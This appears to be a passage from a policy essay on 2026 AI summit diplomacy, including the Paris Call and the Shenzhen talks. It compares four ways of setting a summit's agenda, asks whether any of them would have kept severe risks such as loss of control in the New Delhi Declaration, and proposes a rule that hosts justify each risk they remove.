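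Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The wording is vague, but no summit declaration had mentioned loss of control since the Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024, which China did not sign.

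The American government has also been changing the vocabulary. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be*, reports that in early October seven European countries endorsed an American declaration that drops the term "AI". If the new vocabulary spreads, the name of the Swiss summit could be out of date before it opens.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did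 not sign.

With those four missing, the Paris Call covers only part of the frontier. It has far fewer signatories than the Paris Statement of February 2025. That doesn't necessarily mean governments objected to the subject, since the French may have wanted a small group that could act quickly.

In the Paris Call, France asked governments and companies to sign a text about safety and security, twenty-one months after it hosted a summit that had played down catastrophic risks. France had the same president both times, which suggests that something other than a change of host caused the shift in subject. The summer's incidents are the obvious candidate.

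### How much power does this leave the hosts?

The events of autumn 2026 suggest that a host controls its own declaration but not what governments worry about. France and India left loss of control and cyberattack out of their declarations, yet within seven months of the New Delhi summit, presidents, prime ministers and a king were discussing AI safety without any host having first put the subject back on a programme.

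The omissions may still have done harm. If France and India had continued the Seoul ministers' work on shared risk thresholds, governments might have had definitions and limits ready when the incidents happened. Instead, the Paris Call has no common limits, and the promises from Shenzhen have no details. But two more years of talks might also have produced nothing, since the companies' own thresholds differ widely.

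A host's choice probably matters most for risks that have not yet caused a dramatic incident. In 2023, when loss of control was hypothetical, it took a host to get 28 governments to discuss it, but by late 2026 governments no longer needed a host to raise it. A harm like unfair hiring software, which affects people one at a time, is unlikely to get onto the agenda through a dramatic incident, so its inclusion depends more on who writes the programme.

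### Four ways to set an agenda

Limiting the host's power would therefore help some risks more than others. Velasco and colleagues compare four ways of setting a summit's agenda.

| Model | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | The host chooses topics and deliverables, usually after consulting experts | The host has a strong incentive to make the summit succeed | Topics change from year to year, and unfinished work may lapse |
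| Parallel workstreams | Groups from business, research or civil society write recommendations for the main summit | Specialists can continue work on a subject when the summit's theme changes | Groups may work in isolation, and coordinating them is expensive |
| Three successive hosts | The hosts agree on an 18-month framework, and each sets its own priorities within it | Work continues from one summit to the next | A large country may dominate, and hosts have less freedom to respond to events |
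| Steering committee | An international group sets long-term priorities for the series | Strong institutional memory and expert advice | Members may disagree, and one interest may capture the group |

The Global Partnership on AI used the committee model, and Velasco and colleagues caution that such a committee is ineffective if its non-governmental members are only there for show.

The proposal's summary recommends planning by three successive hosts, modelled on how European Union presidencies work together. The detailed proposal adds a steering committee, drawn from its core group, that would set the agenda for the talks on advanced AI and keep a multi-year roadmap. The host would set the agenda for the larger group. Hosts would also "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables", which greatly limits the reform.

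Some hosts already cooperate. Switzerland worked closely with India to prepare its bid, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, and Switzerland's president has said he looks forward to working with the Emirates (Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026)). India, Switzerland and the Emirates could therefore form the first group of three without any new selection procedure.

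### Would any of them have changed the New Delhi text?

The New Delhi Declaration names no severe risk, so it is a good case for testing the four models. India essentially used the first, in which the host acts alone. Such a host can also keep a severe risk in the declaration, as Britain did at Bletchley, so the result depends on who the host is.

Parallel workstreams would probably not have helped. Paris had a track on trust, but the statement still didn't include cyberattack or malicious use. A separate group can keep a subject under discussion, but somebody still has to get it into the main text. India could have received an excellent paper on biological weapons from such a group and left the subject out of the declaration.

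How well planning by three hosts would work depends on which countries they are. If the group consists of the previous, current and next hosts, India would have worked with France and Switzerland. France had just left severe risks off its agenda, and Switzerland was preparing a summit on innovation and trust, so it is hard to see who would have insisted on covering loss of control. A group formed at Seoul would have been more promising, because South Korea and Britain could have held France and India to the work on thresholds.

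Even then, the timing would have been a problem. An 18-month framework covers three six-month EU presidencies, and it also suited the summits when they were about six months apart. But one agreed at Seoul in May 2024 would have expired in November 2025, three months before the New Delhi summit. New Delhi and Geneva are 16 months apart, so a framework for three summits would now have to last more than two years. The field changes so quickly that the framework might be out of date for most of that time.

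The steering committee would have had the best chance of limiting the host's power. Every member of the proposed core group except China had signed the Seoul ministers' statement on weapons and loss of control. A committee that decided by majority could probably have put those risks on the New Delhi agenda, although the American government had changed in the meantime. If the committee needed consensus, a single objection might have kept them off. Because hosts would keep the final say over deliverables, India could have held the discussion and still published the same declaration.

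The committee would need power over the declaration to guarantee that it included a severe risk. Few governments would want to pay for a summit if a committee had that power. It would also be odd for a core group with no African or Latin American members to overrule a host that had tried to speak for countries left out of the earlier summits.

A weaker rule might achieve nearly as much. Velasco and colleagues recommend standard procedures for handing over from one host to the next, but don't specify what those procedures should contain. They could require each host to begin its first draft with the risks in the previous declaration and publish a reason for every risk it removes. Under this rule, France would have had to explain in 2025 why weapons and loss of control no longer belonged on the list. A government that disagreed could have defended an existing sentence instead of proposing a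 new one.

Hosts could get round such a rule by giving vague reasons for removing a risk, and lists might become very long because removing anything would be awkward. The rule would also have done little in New Delhi, because the list India inherited no longer included the severe risks. Switzerland would face the same problem if it adopted the rule now, unless it started from the Seoul ministers' statement.
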